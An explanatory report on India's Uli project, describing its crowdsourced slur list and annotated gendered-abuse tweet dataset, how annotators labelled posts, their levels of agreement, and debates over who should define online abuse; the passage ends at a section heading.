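# Uli's crowdsourced slur lists and gendered-abuse datasets in Indian languages

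## The Uli project and how its slur list was built

Uli is an Indian project that helps people filter and document the abuse they face online because of their gender or sexuality. Its name is Tamil for "chisel". Tattle Civic Technologies and the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, started the project in June 2021. Tattle is a community of technologists, researchers and artists who build tools and datasets against misinformation and other harmful content. The project has produced a free browser plugin and two open datasets. One is the slur list, a crowdsourced list of abusive words and phrases in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, with notes on each entry. The other is the post dataset, about 23,000 tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English that activists and researchers labelled in 2022.

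Both the slur list and the post dataset go by the name "the Uli dataset", even in Tattle's own writing. The plugin hides the words on the slur list when they appear on web pages. The post dataset contains whole tweets with people's judgements of them, and the team made it to train software to recognise abusive posts whether or not they contain a slur. The team used the first slurs it gathered as search terms to find tweets for this dataset.

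### Abuse that the platforms missed

Gendered abuse is abuse aimed at people for their gender or sexuality. Online it takes many forms. Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023), in *The Uli Dataset*, mention trolling, the sharing of private information without consent and repeated unwanted contact, and they stress that it often continues violence that began offline. Some surveys they cite put its incidence above 50 per cent. Women in public life get a great deal of it. Amnesty International studied the tweets that 95 women politicians received around India's 2019 general election and classed 13.8 per cent of them as abusive, according to DW Akademie, the media-development arm of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. (The Mozilla Foundation, citing the same research, gives the category as "problematic or abusive", which is wider.)

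Some of this abuse contains no offensive words. A video editor at Boomlive, an Indian fact-checking organisation, told DW Akademie about a comment she had seen under women's selfies that cheerfully asked "sweety" whether she was awake yet. The editor took it as stalking, since an answer would tell a stranger when the woman got up and whether she was at home. She reported such comments to Twitter without success. Shivani Yadav, a journalist in Delhi who later labelled Hindi tweets for Uli, had many times reported posts on Twitter and Instagram that she considered very clear attacks on someone's gender or caste, and was told they were not offensive.

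Tattle's *Uli*, the introduction to the project's code, attributes the platforms' poor performance to automated moderation that leans towards English and business models that give companies little incentive to protect people who use other languages. A report from the Centre for Internet and Society on caste-based hate speech found that many platforms listed gender and race as grounds for reporting a post, but not caste. People outside the companies who wanted to do better had almost nothing to start from. English had a widely used public word list, the List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words, but Cheshta Arora (2023), in *…the tool is under development…*, an essay about her time on the Uli team, recalls that Hindi, Tamil and Indian English lacked even a simple list of slurs.

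In 2021, during the project's first months, an app known as "Sulli deals" appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. "Sulli" is a derogatory word that right-wing extremists in India use for Muslim women. The app contained photographs of outspoken Muslim women, taken from public social media. When a visitor clicked to find the "deal of the day", the app showed one woman's picture and her social media handles, as if she were up for auction. Visitors could then share the result on their own pages. Many Twitter accounts took up the hashtag to harass Muslim women. The GitHub account behind the app was gone the next day, but the harassment continued for at least twenty days, according to Cheshta Arora.

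The Mozilla Foundation dates an app of this description to 2022. Arora, who was working on Uli when it happened, places it in the early months of the project, which began in June 2021, so her date is better. The later date probably belongs to a similar app that followed. The campaign relied on a single word that attacks women for both their gender and their religion, and a filter built for English would have missed it.

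### The plugin

Between July and October 2021, the team held interviews and focus groups on Zoom with activists and researchers who worked on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Arora and colleagues report over thirty participants; *Launching Uli*, a notice from IT for Change, an Indian research group that took part in the launch, gives over fifty. The participants' needs shaped the plugin's features, which would hide abusive words, use machine learning to hide abusive tweets, and save screenshots of tweets as evidence for a platform or the police. Tattle's January 2022 newsletter, *Making of Uli*, describes plans to test the word filter and the screenshot tool with 50 users in February. Uli launched publicly in July 2022, with an online panel on the 28th.

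At first the plugin worked only on Twitter. Tarunima Prabhakar, a co-founder of Tattle, told DW Akademie that Twitter was the most open platform and the easiest to collect research data from. The plugin had been downloaded only 80 times by the time of DW Akademie's article, which Tattle dates to May 2023. The team had already found during its demonstrations that most of its intended users accessed social media through phone apps, where a browser plugin doesn't work, and this is one likely reason for the low uptake.

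In July 2023 the team switched off the feature that hid whole tweets, to save effort and computing resources, and made the plugin hide words on every website instead. After that, the plugin relied mainly on the slur list. It scans a page's text for words on the list and covers each one with a black patch.

Grants have paid for most of this work. Omidyar Network India funded the pilot through its Digital Society Challenge. According to Tattle's *The Collective Journey Continues* (2024), support then came from a GitHub programme for community managers of open-source projects and from the Mozilla Foundation. Mozilla's support came through its Data Futures Lab, a fund for new ways of collecting and governing data, where Uli joined the 2023 cohort.

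The two resources developed side by side:

| Date | Slur list | Post dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 2021–22 | About thirty activists and researchers supply the first words | The team collects some 1.3 million tweets, partly by searching for those words |
| March–July 2022 | | Annotators label about 23,000 of the tweets |
| July 2022 | The plugin opens to the public | |
| From about April 2023 | Contributors begin to add notes on each word | |
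| November–December 2023 | Second round of collection, mainly in Malayalam | The team publishes its paper; researchers compete to build abuse detectors from the data |
| April 2024 | Release of more than 600 entries with notes | |
| January 2025 | Uli Community opens to contributors | |

### The first words

The team gathered the first version of the list during the pilot, from the activists and researchers it was interviewing. It had hoped to do much of this in one large online workshop, but that went badly, so it used smaller groups instead. For English, it also drew on Hatebase, an existing collection of hate-speech terms. The team treated Indian English separately at the request of some of the activists, who felt that the English people write in India, mixed with words from other Indian languages in Roman letters, was distinct enough to need it.

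The entries include more than swear words. Prabhakar (2022), in *Why We Built Uli's Redaction of Slurs Feature*, describes a few kinds of language she had in mind. Some are open slurs, most of them sexual, many of which insult a man through his mother or sister. Others are dog-whistles, phrases whose hostile meaning perhaps only an inner group understands. Others are disguised, either by deliberate misspelling or by using a harmless English word that sounds like a slur in Hindi or Tamil. An outsider could miss much of this. Dharini Priscilla, who worked on the Tamil entries, said in Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) that many Tamil slurs change even from one city to the next, which she saw less in English.

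Such a list goes out of date quickly, because people keep inventing spellings that get past automatic filters. Prabhakar asked readers to send in missing words by Twitter or email. By May 2023 the list had over 500 terms, according to DW Akademie.

### What the notes record

Until then the list was little more than words, and a bare word gives no hint of how bad it is, whom it hurts or whether friends use it with each other. Around April 2023, George (2025), in *The Making of Hover-For-Metadata*, recalls, the team began to ask contributors for this further information, which it calls metadata. The fields, as Chandhiramowuli, Wang and Taylor (2026), in *Can Data Work be Reparative?*, describe them in their study of Tattle's work, are these:

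- **Severity**: how harsh the word is.
- **Casual use**: whether people also use the word without hostile intent. In Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023), a newsletter from July of that year, the team gives the case of a word that passes between friends.
- **What makes it problematic**: an explanation of the harm, for a reader who does not see it.
- **Category**: the kind of prejudice involved. There were ten: gendered, sexualised, religion, sexual identity, ethnicity, political affiliation, caste, class, body shaming and ableist (demeaning to disabled people).

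George and the July newsletter add another property, whether a word has been "appropriated", meaning that the people it targets have taken it over for themselves. Tattle's example is "slut", which most people hear as a misogynist insult but some feminists reclaimed in the SlutWalk protest marches. Appropriation differs from casual use, since a word can be common in banter among people it never targeted without being reclaimed.

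The mild word "Bihari" illustrates how the fields work together, though it is not known to be on the list. It is the ordinary name for someone from the Indian state of Bihar, but students at a workshop that Tattle (2025) ran at Kalindi College pointed out that people sometimes use it as a slur against those who come from there. A contributor might mark its severity as low and its casual use as yes, since most people who say it mean no insult. The appropriation field is awkward to fill in because Biharis have no need to reclaim what was simply their name. The explanation would be the most important field. It would have to say that the insult lies in treating a person's place of origin as shameful, and that the same word is innocent in a sentence about where someone grew up. Ethnicity is the closest of the ten categories, but it is not a good fit because none of them is region or place of origin.

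Contributors found the same kind of gap in real entries. Some pointed out that certain Hindi slurs, which the list already treated as gendered and sexualised, also demean sex work as an occupation, and they proposed adding "profession" as a category. Contributors could therefore challenge the form as well as fill it in, which Chandhiramowuli and colleagues regard as rare in this kind of work.

The notes also serve people who use the plugin. In October 2022 two university teachers, Usha Raman and Seema Mathur, tried an early version and said it might be useful in teaching, since people often do not know that a word they use is hurtful. According to George, the idea sat for about a year or more before a student volunteer, Hardik, turned it into a feature. A reader who moves the cursor over a hidden word can now see why it is on the list, which matters more to that reader than the severity grade.

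### Growth from 500 entries to 650

In 2023 Tattle took on four partner organisations. Feminism in India and Khabar Lahariya are feminist media outlets that attract abuse for what they publish. Point of View is a Mumbai organisation that works with women, girls and queer and trans people, and Nazariya is a queer feminist resource group. Tattle wanted Point of View and Nazariya in particular to help make the slur list more like a dictionary of abuse, with the nuances of usage that the first version lacked.

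The team ran a second round of collection late that year, during the 16 Days of Activism, an annual campaign against gender-based violence. It reported in the December issue of Tattle's *Making of Uli* (2023) that in two weeks it had added over fifty new words in Malayalam and more than 300 annotations to slurs on the list. That is about six annotations for every new word, so much of the work went into describing words rather than finding them. Akash SS of the Citizen Digital Foundation led most of the Malayalam work. With volunteers also translating the website, Tattle could now say that Uli supported a fourth language.

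The partners contributed mainly through live sessions in the spring of 2024, and Chandhiramowuli and colleagues followed those held in April. Once a week, eight to ten people from the four organisations met on Zoom for an hour. They began by talking in small groups, partly to get to know each other, and then added and annotated slurs together in a shared spreadsheet. Tattle paid the organisations for taking part. It also kept the meetings short and a week apart, and opened the documents to contributors only during sessions, so that nobody had to read pages of abuse alone. DW Akademie had reported that one annotator left the earlier tweet-labelling work halfway through because the material disturbed her.

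On 25 April 2024 the Mozilla Foundation (2024) announced the expanded list, which had more than 600 entries in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English, each now with metadata. Tattle was still holding annotation sessions for this round with its partners in late May. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues reported more than 650 entries in a study published in 2026, but that figure dates from 2024, when they did their fieldwork (April to December). Tattle gave no newer figure when it described the state of Uli in March 2026, so the list's current size is uncertain.

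On those figures, the list grew by about 150 entries between the spring of 2023 and the end of 2024. That is slow for four languages in which people constantly coin new abuse, but it is about what one would expect when a few people discuss each word in a weekly meeting.

### Uli Community, and who approves an entry

In January 2025 Tattle tried to open up the process by launching Uli Community with version 0.2.0 of the plugin. Anyone can sign up, see what others have contributed and download approved contributions to their own machine. Kaustubha (2025) explains in *Tech Developments on Uli-2025* that users create an account with an email address, then add slurs and their metadata under "My Contributions". Another button fetches the latest version of the crowdsourced list. The account keeps a person's contributions together across browsers and lets Tattle count them. Kaustubha also mentions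 the possibility of rewarding contributors later.

Users can also keep a personal block list, and Uli hides any word on it from the pages they visit. This reduces the need to add words to the shared list, since users can hide a word that upsets them without persuading the rest of the community that it is a slur.

Proposals have come from outside India too. In October 2024, at an online session on abuse against women politicians, participants offered slurs in Filipino.

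In its timeline, Tattle refers to "approved community contributions" without naming who approves them or by what test. In June 2023 one of the developers opened a task on the project's public to-do list, "Finalize a Governance Structure to resolve conflicts amongst contributions", which was still open a year later. Conflicts are likely because several people can annotate the same word, and one may find it harmless while another finds it deeply hurtful. Removal is a little clearer, since a user who thinks a word should come off the list can write to Tattle and give a compelling reason. That suggests that Tattle's staff have the final say on removals, and perhaps on additions too, though Tattle has published no rule to that effect.

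## How activists labelled 23,000 tweets

The team made the post dataset partly to catch abuse like the "sweety" comment under women's selfies, which contains no slur to hide. Researchers had already published collections of hateful or offensive posts in Hindi and Tamil, but most dealt with hate speech or offensive language in general, as the literature review in *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024) shows. The Uli team wanted posts that people had judged specifically for gendered abuse.

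### Choosing the tweets

The team gathered about 1.3 million tweets from 2018 to 2021. It searched for slurs and other keywords, and collected replies to prominent women and tweets from accounts known for abuse. It then masked user handles so that annotators would not see who had sent or received a tweet.

The team could not label all 1.3 million tweets by hand, because one reading would have taken 32,500 hours at the 40 posts an hour it later expected of its annotators. A random sample, the usual alternative, would have contained too little abuse. Cheshta Arora mentions an estimate that about 2 per cent of social media content is hate speech. At that rate, a random 8,000 tweets would include 160 hateful ones, and only some of those would be about gender. A program that labelled every tweet harmless would be right 98 per cent of the time. The 1.3 million tweets presumably contained a higher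 share of abuse than Twitter as a whole, but a search for keywords and replies also brings in a lot of ordinary conversation.

The team therefore sorted the tweets before anyone read them. It ran existing classifiers, programs that score how likely a text is to be abusive, and averaged their scores for each tweet. It then divided the averages into bands and drew a set number of tweets from each. For example, a tweet scored 0.32 by one classifier and 0.60 by another would average 0.46, and the team drew 1,000 tweets from the band containing that value. A tweet in a sparsely filled band was more likely to be selected than one in a crowded band.

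This method brought in many tweets that were likely abusive and many doubtful cases, where human opinion is most useful. The low-scoring bands also contained some abuse that the classifiers had missed, and software trained only on high-scoring tweets would have kept missing it.

The post dataset isn't representative of Twitter. The counts that Arora and colleagues published imply that annotators found gendered abuse roughly a third of the time they read an English post and half the time they read a Hindi or Tamil one, when they imagined it was aimed at a woman or another likely target. These proportions don't measure how common such abuse is on Indian Twitter. A program trained on them may also raise too many false alarms on an ordinary feed unless its developers correct for the difference.

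The searches also favoured tweets that contained a known slur, came from a notorious account or replied to a famous woman. They would probably have missed a stranger with no record of abuse who pestered an unknown student in polite language. Twitter itself was a narrow source. Cheshta Arora reports that participants in the team's failed 2021 workshop said images did more harm than text in the subcontinent and most people used Facebook and Instagram. One participant said that only "an urban, English-speaking elite" used Twitter.

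### Why there are two questions about abuse

In December 2021, Tattle reported that the four people drafting the guidelines could not agree on how to label two sample posts. One dismissed a case in the news as "politically planted". The other was a vague reply to someone that ended with the hashtag #FeministMafia. The team's different professional backgrounds led them to different views. In *To think of interdisciplinarity as intercurrence*, Arora and Prabhakar (2023) describe a core team that included a computer scientist, a social scientist and an activist with over a decade of work in the LGBT community. They argued over which abuse counted as gendered, how to allow for caste and religion, and whose perspective should come first. They eventually let the annotators make the final decision on each post.

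The annotators still needed a common set of questions. By January 2022, after two months of what Tattle called "head-breaking", the team had settled on three. It also used practice in pairs on 100 posts. Practice of this sort is useful because it exposes instructions that two people read in different ways. The questions use the project's term "marginalised gender", which covers women and people who are targeted over their gender identity or sexuality:

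- The undirected question: is the post gendered abuse when it is not directed at a person of marginalised gender?
- The directed question: is the post gendered abuse when it is directed at a person of marginalised gender?
- The explicit-language question: does the post contain slurs or aggressive language, whatever its intent?

An annotator saw all three questions for each post and could skip any of them. The answers are independent, so a post can get a yes to any combination.

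Some tweets attack a man with crude words for a woman's anatomy. A single question about abuse would have been simpler, but annotators might have disagreed on these tweets, some saying no because the target was a man and others yes because the insult degrades women. They could not see the handles, but Tattle found that they guessed from context whom a tweet was meant for. The undirected question let them record that the words were abusive even though no woman had received them.

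The directed question covers the opposite case, where mild words become nasty when aimed at someone. Cheshta Arora recalls that the team did not let annotators mark "good morning" as creepy, but they could mark "you are cute" if they imagined it sent to a woman. Tattle explained in January 2022 that the team thought directed abuse did more harm because it drives journalists, activists and other public figures out of the conversation. The team also wanted this question to cover attacks on women through their caste or religion. It deliberately avoided a detailed list of types and relied on the annotators' knowledge.

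One post in that January newsletter illustrates how the questions work. With the handle removed, it reads "Just a normal day for a Feminist and Victim card gang".

For the directed question, an annotator imagines that a woman has received the tweet. The tweet then becomes an accusation that she is exploiting a false grievance, in a phrase that people often use against women who speak up. Tattle's own answer to the question was yes.

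The undirected question is harder to answer. Without a recipient, the post is a sneer at feminists in general. Tattle gave it as an example for the directed question only, which suggests the answer here is no. But the example of a yes to the undirected question was a tweet complaining of false cases under section 498A, the Indian law against cruelty to wives by husbands and in-laws. That tweet contains no slur and is not aimed at any woman either. An annotator who considered it abusive could fairly say the same of contempt for feminists, so two careful people could easily give different answers.

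The explicit-language question is the easiest of the three. The post is sarcastic, but it contains no slur and is hardly aggressive, so the answer is probably no. At the time, Tattle planned for the plugin to hide only posts with a yes to all three questions, so this one would have stayed visible.

### Mixed-up definitions

Users of the data can easily confuse the directed and undirected questions. The paper's final definitions seem to swap them, whereas the January newsletter explains them correctly. In the paper's results, label 1 is the undirected question and label 2 the directed one, but Vaidya and colleagues, who ran a competition on the data in late 2023, use the opposite order. A competition score for "label 1" and the paper's agreement figure for "label 1" therefore refer to different questions.

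The annotators' answers suggest that this report has the names of the two abuse questions, "directed" and "undirected", the right way round. A remark is usually worse when it is aimed at a woman, so if the names are right, annotators who answered the two questions differently should mostly have said yes to the directed question and no to the undirected one. At least one annotator answered them differently on 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the total. Adding up the paper's counts for each annotator gives 5,956 answers that fit this pattern and 1,035 that go the other way.

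The 1,035 are still odd. Some may come from annotators who judged who the real target was instead of imagining one, as the instructions required. Such an annotator might read a tweet that insults a man through his mother and answer yes to "not directed at a person of marginalised gender" and no to "directed", as if the two were alternatives. The wording allows this because "not directed at a person of marginalised gender" can mean aimed at nobody or aimed at a man. One Tamil annotator gave 234 answers of this kind and only 29 of the expected kind, while one English annotator gave 4 and 547. Arora and colleagues warn against using these counts to compare annotators' opinions, because each annotator labelled a different number of posts. But the Tamil annotator's lopsided ratio is more likely to come from a different reading of the questions than from a different view of abuse.

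In each of the 6,058 posts, one person gave different answers to two questions, rather than two people disagreeing. The team had hoped to record such differences. Of these posts, 3,094 are in Hindi. That is 40 per cent of all Hindi posts, compared with about 18 per cent in English and 20 per cent in Tamil. With a single question, the annotators would have had to choose one of their two answers for each post. The count doesn't show that they were right to draw the distinction, or that another person would have drawn it on the same posts.

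### The annotators

All the annotators identified as women or as members of the LGBTQIA community in South Asia. The team recruited them from the activists, journalists, community influencers and members of community organisations it had met during the project. The annotators came from a range of regions and social backgrounds.

Sources differ on how many annotators there were. According to the paper, 20 people began and 16 finished. Cheshta Arora writes that the team invited 18, six for each language, and Vaidya and colleagues also give 18. Both may be true if the team had 18 places and refilled some when people left. The paper's table of individual answers lists 17 annotators, so the published data includes work by at least one person who did not finish.

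The team paid annotators 8 rupees a post. At the expected 40 posts an hour, that came to 320 rupees, or about four US dollars at the time. This pace gave annotators a minute and a half to read each tweet, imagine it with and without a target and judge its tone. Those who took longer earned less per hour. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that they had little guidance on what to pay experts for such work, and they left the question of fair pay for further research. They also found that annotators differed in how much time they could give, whether they had a suitable device and how used they were to working online.

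Besides being paid, Uli's annotators were credited as co-authors of the paper about the dataset. Jungs de Almeida, D'Ignazio and Suresh (2026), who worked with journalists and activists to annotate news about gender-related violence, observe that AI projects often treat data workers as interchangeable units. Tattle's *Designing a Tool to Chisel Away at Online Abuse* (2024) lists making labour visible among the project's design principles. It also quotes Prabhakar's concern that people under an oppressive government may not want anyone to know they worked on such a tool, which makes it unclear what recognition should mean. The data files identify annotators by codes instead of names.

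The preprint lists 25 authors, but the citation record for the version published at a workshop on online abuse in June 2024 lists only ten. Those left out include Shivani Yadav, the Delhi journalist who labelled Hindi tweets.

### How far they agreed

The finished dataset has 23,266 posts: 7,638 in English, 7,714 in Hindi and 7,914 in Tamil. Tattle has also written of "over 24,000 tweets" in four languages, but the fourth language, Malayalam, is part of the slur list, not this dataset. About four posts in five had a single annotator. Most of the rest had three, and a few Tamil posts had as many as six.

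The pay and the exposure to abuse are likely reasons why not every post had three annotators. The annotators produced about 33,000 sets of answers in total, which would take about 820 hours at the expected speed. Having three annotators for every post would have required 70,000 sets, with more than twice the pay and exposure to abuse.

Where a post had more than one annotator, the team could measure how well they agreed. It used Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that actually occurred with the disagreement that chance would produce:

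alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose that annotators say yes to a third of posts. Two people who answered at random at that rate would disagree on 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 of posts, or about 44 per cent. If real annotators disagree on 22 per cent, which is half the chance level, alpha is 0.5. Alpha is 1 if they never disagree and 0 if they do no better than chance.

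Arora and colleagues report these values:

| Language | Undirected question | Directed question | Explicit-language question |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.402 | 0.258 | 0.350 |
| Hindi | 0.396 | 0.314 | 0.501 |
| Tamil | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.721 |

Agreement was better than chance throughout, but mostly weak. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data that score at least 0.8 and drawing only tentative conclusions from scores between 0.667 and 0.8. Only the Tamil answers on explicit language meet either threshold.

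The directed question had the lowest alpha in every language, and the English value was the lowest, at 0.258. If annotators said yes to about a third of these posts, as they did across the English data, any two of them disagreed on roughly one post in three. This is unsurprising, since each annotator had to imagine a recipient and a situation, and these would differ. Confusion over the wording may have lowered the figure further. Alpha is the same whether people disagree because of different experiences, different readings of the instructions or tiredness.

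In Hindi and Tamil, the same annotators reading the same posts agreed much better on explicit language, where they could point to specific words, so carelessness alone is a poor explanation for their disagreement. English annotators, however, agreed less on explicit language than on the undirected question. Arora and colleagues could not say why agreement differed so much between languages. They suggest that the posts themselves were different, that each group understood the guidelines in its own way, or that some groups had more varied backgrounds. Tamil's higher scores therefore don't prove that its annotators did better work, since people with similar experiences would also agree more.

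Other researchers have reached higher agreement on a related task. *Using psychological theory to ground guidelines for the annotation of misogynistic language* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.68 for an annotation scheme based on psychological research. Kappa also corrects for chance, but the posts and the task were different, so the scores are only loosely comparable. Detailed schemes tend to raise agreement because they settle many disputable cases in advance. Uli's team chose to leave those cases to the annotators, which explains some of the disagreement.

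The alpha values come from the roughly 4,700 posts, a fifth of the dataset, that had more than one annotator. Only one person labelled each of the other 18,500 or so, and nobody knows how many of those labels a second annotator would have changed. An allocation mistake in an early batch gave a little evidence of how consistent a single annotator is. Some annotators received posts they had already labelled, and on five of these, three in Hindi and two in Tamil, the annotator gave a different label every time. The team kept the conflicting answers and recorded their average, so a few labels in the data are decimals instead of a yes or no.

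## Whose judgment should define abuse

The Uli team chose activists and researchers to label its data instead of crowd workers, who do such work online for small fees. It believed that people who have faced abuse, or helped others deal with it, recognise harms that outsiders miss. Participants in the 2021 interviews wanted the software to catch posts that platforms leave up because the posts break no rule. For example, a moderator following a rulebook would see the "sweety" comment as only a friendly question.

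Zeerak Waseem tested a version of this idea in *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?* (2016). Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled tweets for racism and sexism, as did crowd workers, and Waseem trained classifiers on each set of labels. The classifiers trained on the activists' labels performed better, which Arora and colleagues consider especially relevant to Uli. The crowd workers also labelled more tweets as hateful than the activists did, which counts against the suspicion that activists are too quick to label things as abuse.

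The experiment is weaker evidence than it seems, because a classifier's score measures how closely it reproduces someone's labels. If activists label both the training and test data, a high score shows that their labels are consistent enough for a classifier to reproduce, but not that they are correct. Uli's annotators agreed only weakly on what was abusive, so the advantage may not carry over to them.

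The project's case also depends on each user filtering only her own feed, which is what the team designed Uli for. The participants did not worry about the software hiding too much. They said it was acceptable to over-filter some kinds of speech, such as hate speech, for the person under attack. Arora and colleagues therefore warn that their definition of gendered abuse may be broader than those behind other datasets.

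### When the same labels serve a platform

Suppose 20 of every 1,000 posts are abusive, and a filter catches 18 of them but also hides 98 of the 980 harmless ones. More than five-sixths of the posts it hides are then harmless. A woman who runs this filter on her own feed misses 98 posts she might have liked, but she may find that acceptable, and she can switch the filter off. If a platform uses the same filter to delete posts, the 98 harmless posts disappear for everyone, and the people who wrote them never agreed to the filtering.

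The directed question makes the problem worse, because it let annotators mark even "you are cute" as abusive. A user can reasonably hide such remarks from strangers, but a platform that deleted them would interfere with conversations between many couples and friends. The argument for tolerating over-filtering therefore holds if the platform offers the filter as an option that each user controls, but not if the platform removes posts.

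A chatbot filter can harm the person the labels should protect. A woman might paste in an abusive message to ask what a word means or to draft a complaint to the police, and the filter would block her request because it contains abuse. Even a personal filter can harm her if it hides a threat she needed to know about.

A broad filter could also misjudge a lot of harmless talk about gender. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) studied random comments on popular YouTube channels in India, Kenya and Nigeria. About three in ten referred to gender. Of those on whose attitude annotators agreed, only 18 per cent were negative.

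Tattle has nevertheless considered offering the slur list to platforms. Most contributors Chandhiramowuli and colleagues interviewed favoured letting platforms use Tattle's datasets, even for free. One said that "not engaging with big tech platforms is not an option", arguing that the companies would otherwise have fixed the problem already. The slur list suits this use better than the post dataset because its notes at least show when a word also has harmless uses.

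A related objection is that trolls could turn the filters on marginalised speakers. Cheshta Arora describes raising this with a queer feminist, who dismissed the concern, saying nobody would care as long as the tool helped those under attack. That is a good answer for the plugin, where a troll can hide posts only from himself, but a poor one for a platform that applies one list to everybody. Anyone can now propose words through Uli Community, and if a hostile group proposed the name that a community uses for itself, Tattle's approval would be the main safeguard.

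### How Meta decides what is a slur

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, bases its own slur lists on a rule. Its *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) defines a slur as an inherently offensive word used as an insult for a protected characteristic. Regional teams study how people use a candidate word locally and collect at least 50 posts that contain it. Policy teams then check the evidence against the company's rules.

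Reviewers may allow a word on the lists when speakers clearly apply it to themselves, use it in another sense, or report or condemn its use. If the context is missing and no exception applies, reviewers lean towards treating the post as a violation. Staff audit the lists every year, and Meta asks civil society groups to suggest words.

In some ways Meta's method is more careful than Uli's. Uli doesn't require contributors to produce 50 examples. Meta also keeps separate lists for regions that share a language, whereas Uli's slur list is organised by language.

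The larger difference is who has authority. People targeted by a slur can suggest it to Meta through an organisation, but Meta employees decide whether it meets the company's definition. Uli's contributors describe the harm themselves, although Tattle seems to make the final decision on removals. Meta gives no figures on how many suggestions it accepts. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues cite a review by members of Meta's Trusted Partner programme, in which outside organisations report harmful content. The review found that the programme had too few resources and left much of the burden and risk to the partners.

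A company can also change its rules for reasons unrelated to the people those rules protect. In *Web(er) of Hate*, a survey of 135 datasets on hate speech and similar harms, Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) point out that both Meta and X have changed their policies on transphobic speech. Labels based on the old policies would be out of date, even if the abuse felt the same to trans people.

### One definition or many views

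In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue that dataset creators should choose between two aims. In descriptive annotation, they ask annotators for their own judgement and treat differences between them as information. In prescriptive annotation, they give annotators a definition to apply, whatever the annotators personally think. A platform enforcing a policy needs prescriptive annotation, while a researcher studying how opinions vary needs descriptive annotation.

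They tested the contrast on 60 people, who each labelled the same 200 tweets. Twenty said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.20. Another twenty applied detailed guidelines and reached 0.78. The last twenty got only a short definition of hate speech and reached 0.15, no better than the first group.

Uli's team wanted some of both. It wrote guidelines and, as Cheshta Arora recalls, told some annotators not to overthink and others to be more expansive. But it also left hard cases to their judgement and published each annotator's answers. Röttger and colleagues warn that data from such a mixed approach may neither record a range of views nor apply one view consistently. This applies to most of the post dataset, because posts with a single annotator can't show a range of views and the guidelines left too much open for annotators to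 apply one view consistently.

Where several people had labelled a post, the team tested its classifiers against the majority label. Suppose two annotators read a tweet as an ordinary insult, while a third, who is Dalit (from the castes that others treated as untouchable), recognises a way of degrading Dalit women. The majority label is "not abuse". A classifier that labels the tweet as abuse is then marked wrong, even though the project recruited the third annotator to recognise such abuse.

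Arora and colleagues list majority voting among the limitations of their work. Other researchers can avoid it by using the individual answers, either to train a classifier on the proportion of annotators who said yes, one-third in this example, or to model each annotator separately. Three people are still not a good sample of opinion. Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of views on a single post would take dozens of annotators, if not hundreds.

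A project could also write a detailed rule with people who have experience of abuse, then have annotators apply it. This would suit a platform better, and outsiders could read the rule and dispute it. Koch and colleagues combined shared rules with three annotators for every comment and kept all the individual labels. Agreement on whether a comment's treatment of gender was negative, positive or neutral (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.83 in India but 0.49 in Nigeria under the same guidelines, so rules evidently don't guarantee agreement. The people who write the rules also settle disputes in advance, and so decide whose experience counts.

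### Words that change with the speaker

If a woman announces that she is joining a SlutWalk march and a stranger replies by calling her a slut, both use the word, but only the stranger is being abusive. Tattle called the question of who defines a slur one of the fundamental conflicts in developing Uli, because software that learns from patterns has to classify a word as either a slur or not.

Tattle responds by giving users more information and control through the notes, personal block lists and requests for removal. This helps a reader who wonders why a word has vanished from her screen, but the plugin still can't distinguish the marcher's post from the stranger's and covers the word in both.

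Participants in the 2021 interviews told the team that abuse depends on who is speaking, to whom, and what is happening in the world at the time. The post dataset should capture more of this context than a slur list, because annotators judged whole tweets, but masking the user handles removed much of the evidence about speaker and recipient. Two annotators could therefore label the same tweet differently and each be right, given the speaker and recipient they had assumed.

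Some abuse is apparent only across several messages. Cheshta Arora asks whether a text can be creepy in itself, or whether the creepiness comes from sending it repeatedly. A stranger who sends "good morning" fifty times may be stalking someone, even though a single such message is harmless. An annotator who sees one message at a time can't tell the difference, however much abuse she has experienced.

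### Activists as a sample

Most of Uli's annotators lived in large cities such as Delhi, Bangalore, Pune and Chennai. Tamil slurs can differ between cities, so an annotator in Chennai might not recognise an insult from a small town. Activists think about gender more than most people do, and may have firmer views about it.

The project chose people for their experience rather than trying to poll the Indian public, and at least a third of them identified as Muslim or Dalit. *ALTO* (2026), which covers online gender-based violence in Africa and the Levant, similarly recruited women who belonged to civil society organisations or consulted for them, and acknowledges that annotators of a single gender cannot supply every perspective. Most projects disclose much less about their annotators. Wang and colleagues found that 78 of the 135 datasets they surveyed gave no information on annotators' demographics,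 and only seven reported annotators' previous experience with the subject, with social media or with online abuse.

Wang and colleagues also observe that researchers can more easily train a small, hand-picked group to share one view. Uli's group was small and hand-picked, but its members agreed only weakly, which suggests that the team did not impose its opinion on them.

Workshops in Coimbatore, Tamil Nadu, give some idea of what a broader group might think. In January 2026 Tattle spent three days discussing online abuse with more than 340 students at Kumaraguru College of Liberal Arts and Sciences. According to Tattle's *Slur, Safety and Social Media* (2026), most of the male students considered toxic behaviour in online games normal, and women largely disagreed. Women regularly used the platforms' reporting tools, while men saw no need for them. Some participants asked whether gendered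 abuse was overhyped, and others insisted it was serious. When Tattle presented Tamil words from the slur list, the students reacted with shock and nervous laughter.

Tattle does not say how many doubters there were, and the students did not label any posts. Still, a representative panel would presumably include people like the doubters. Their votes would improve the data if its purpose were to record what Indians in general consider abusive. But those votes would be poor evidence of what drives women offline, because people who seldom receive such messages have little reason to know.

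Activists can't speak for every woman or queer person who faces abuse either. In *Participation in AI*, Uli team members Prabhakar, Arora and Arora (2025) acknowledge differences within the community and unequal participation. They argue that people can still trust such a project if it stays committed to ways of involving them.

### What the participants wanted

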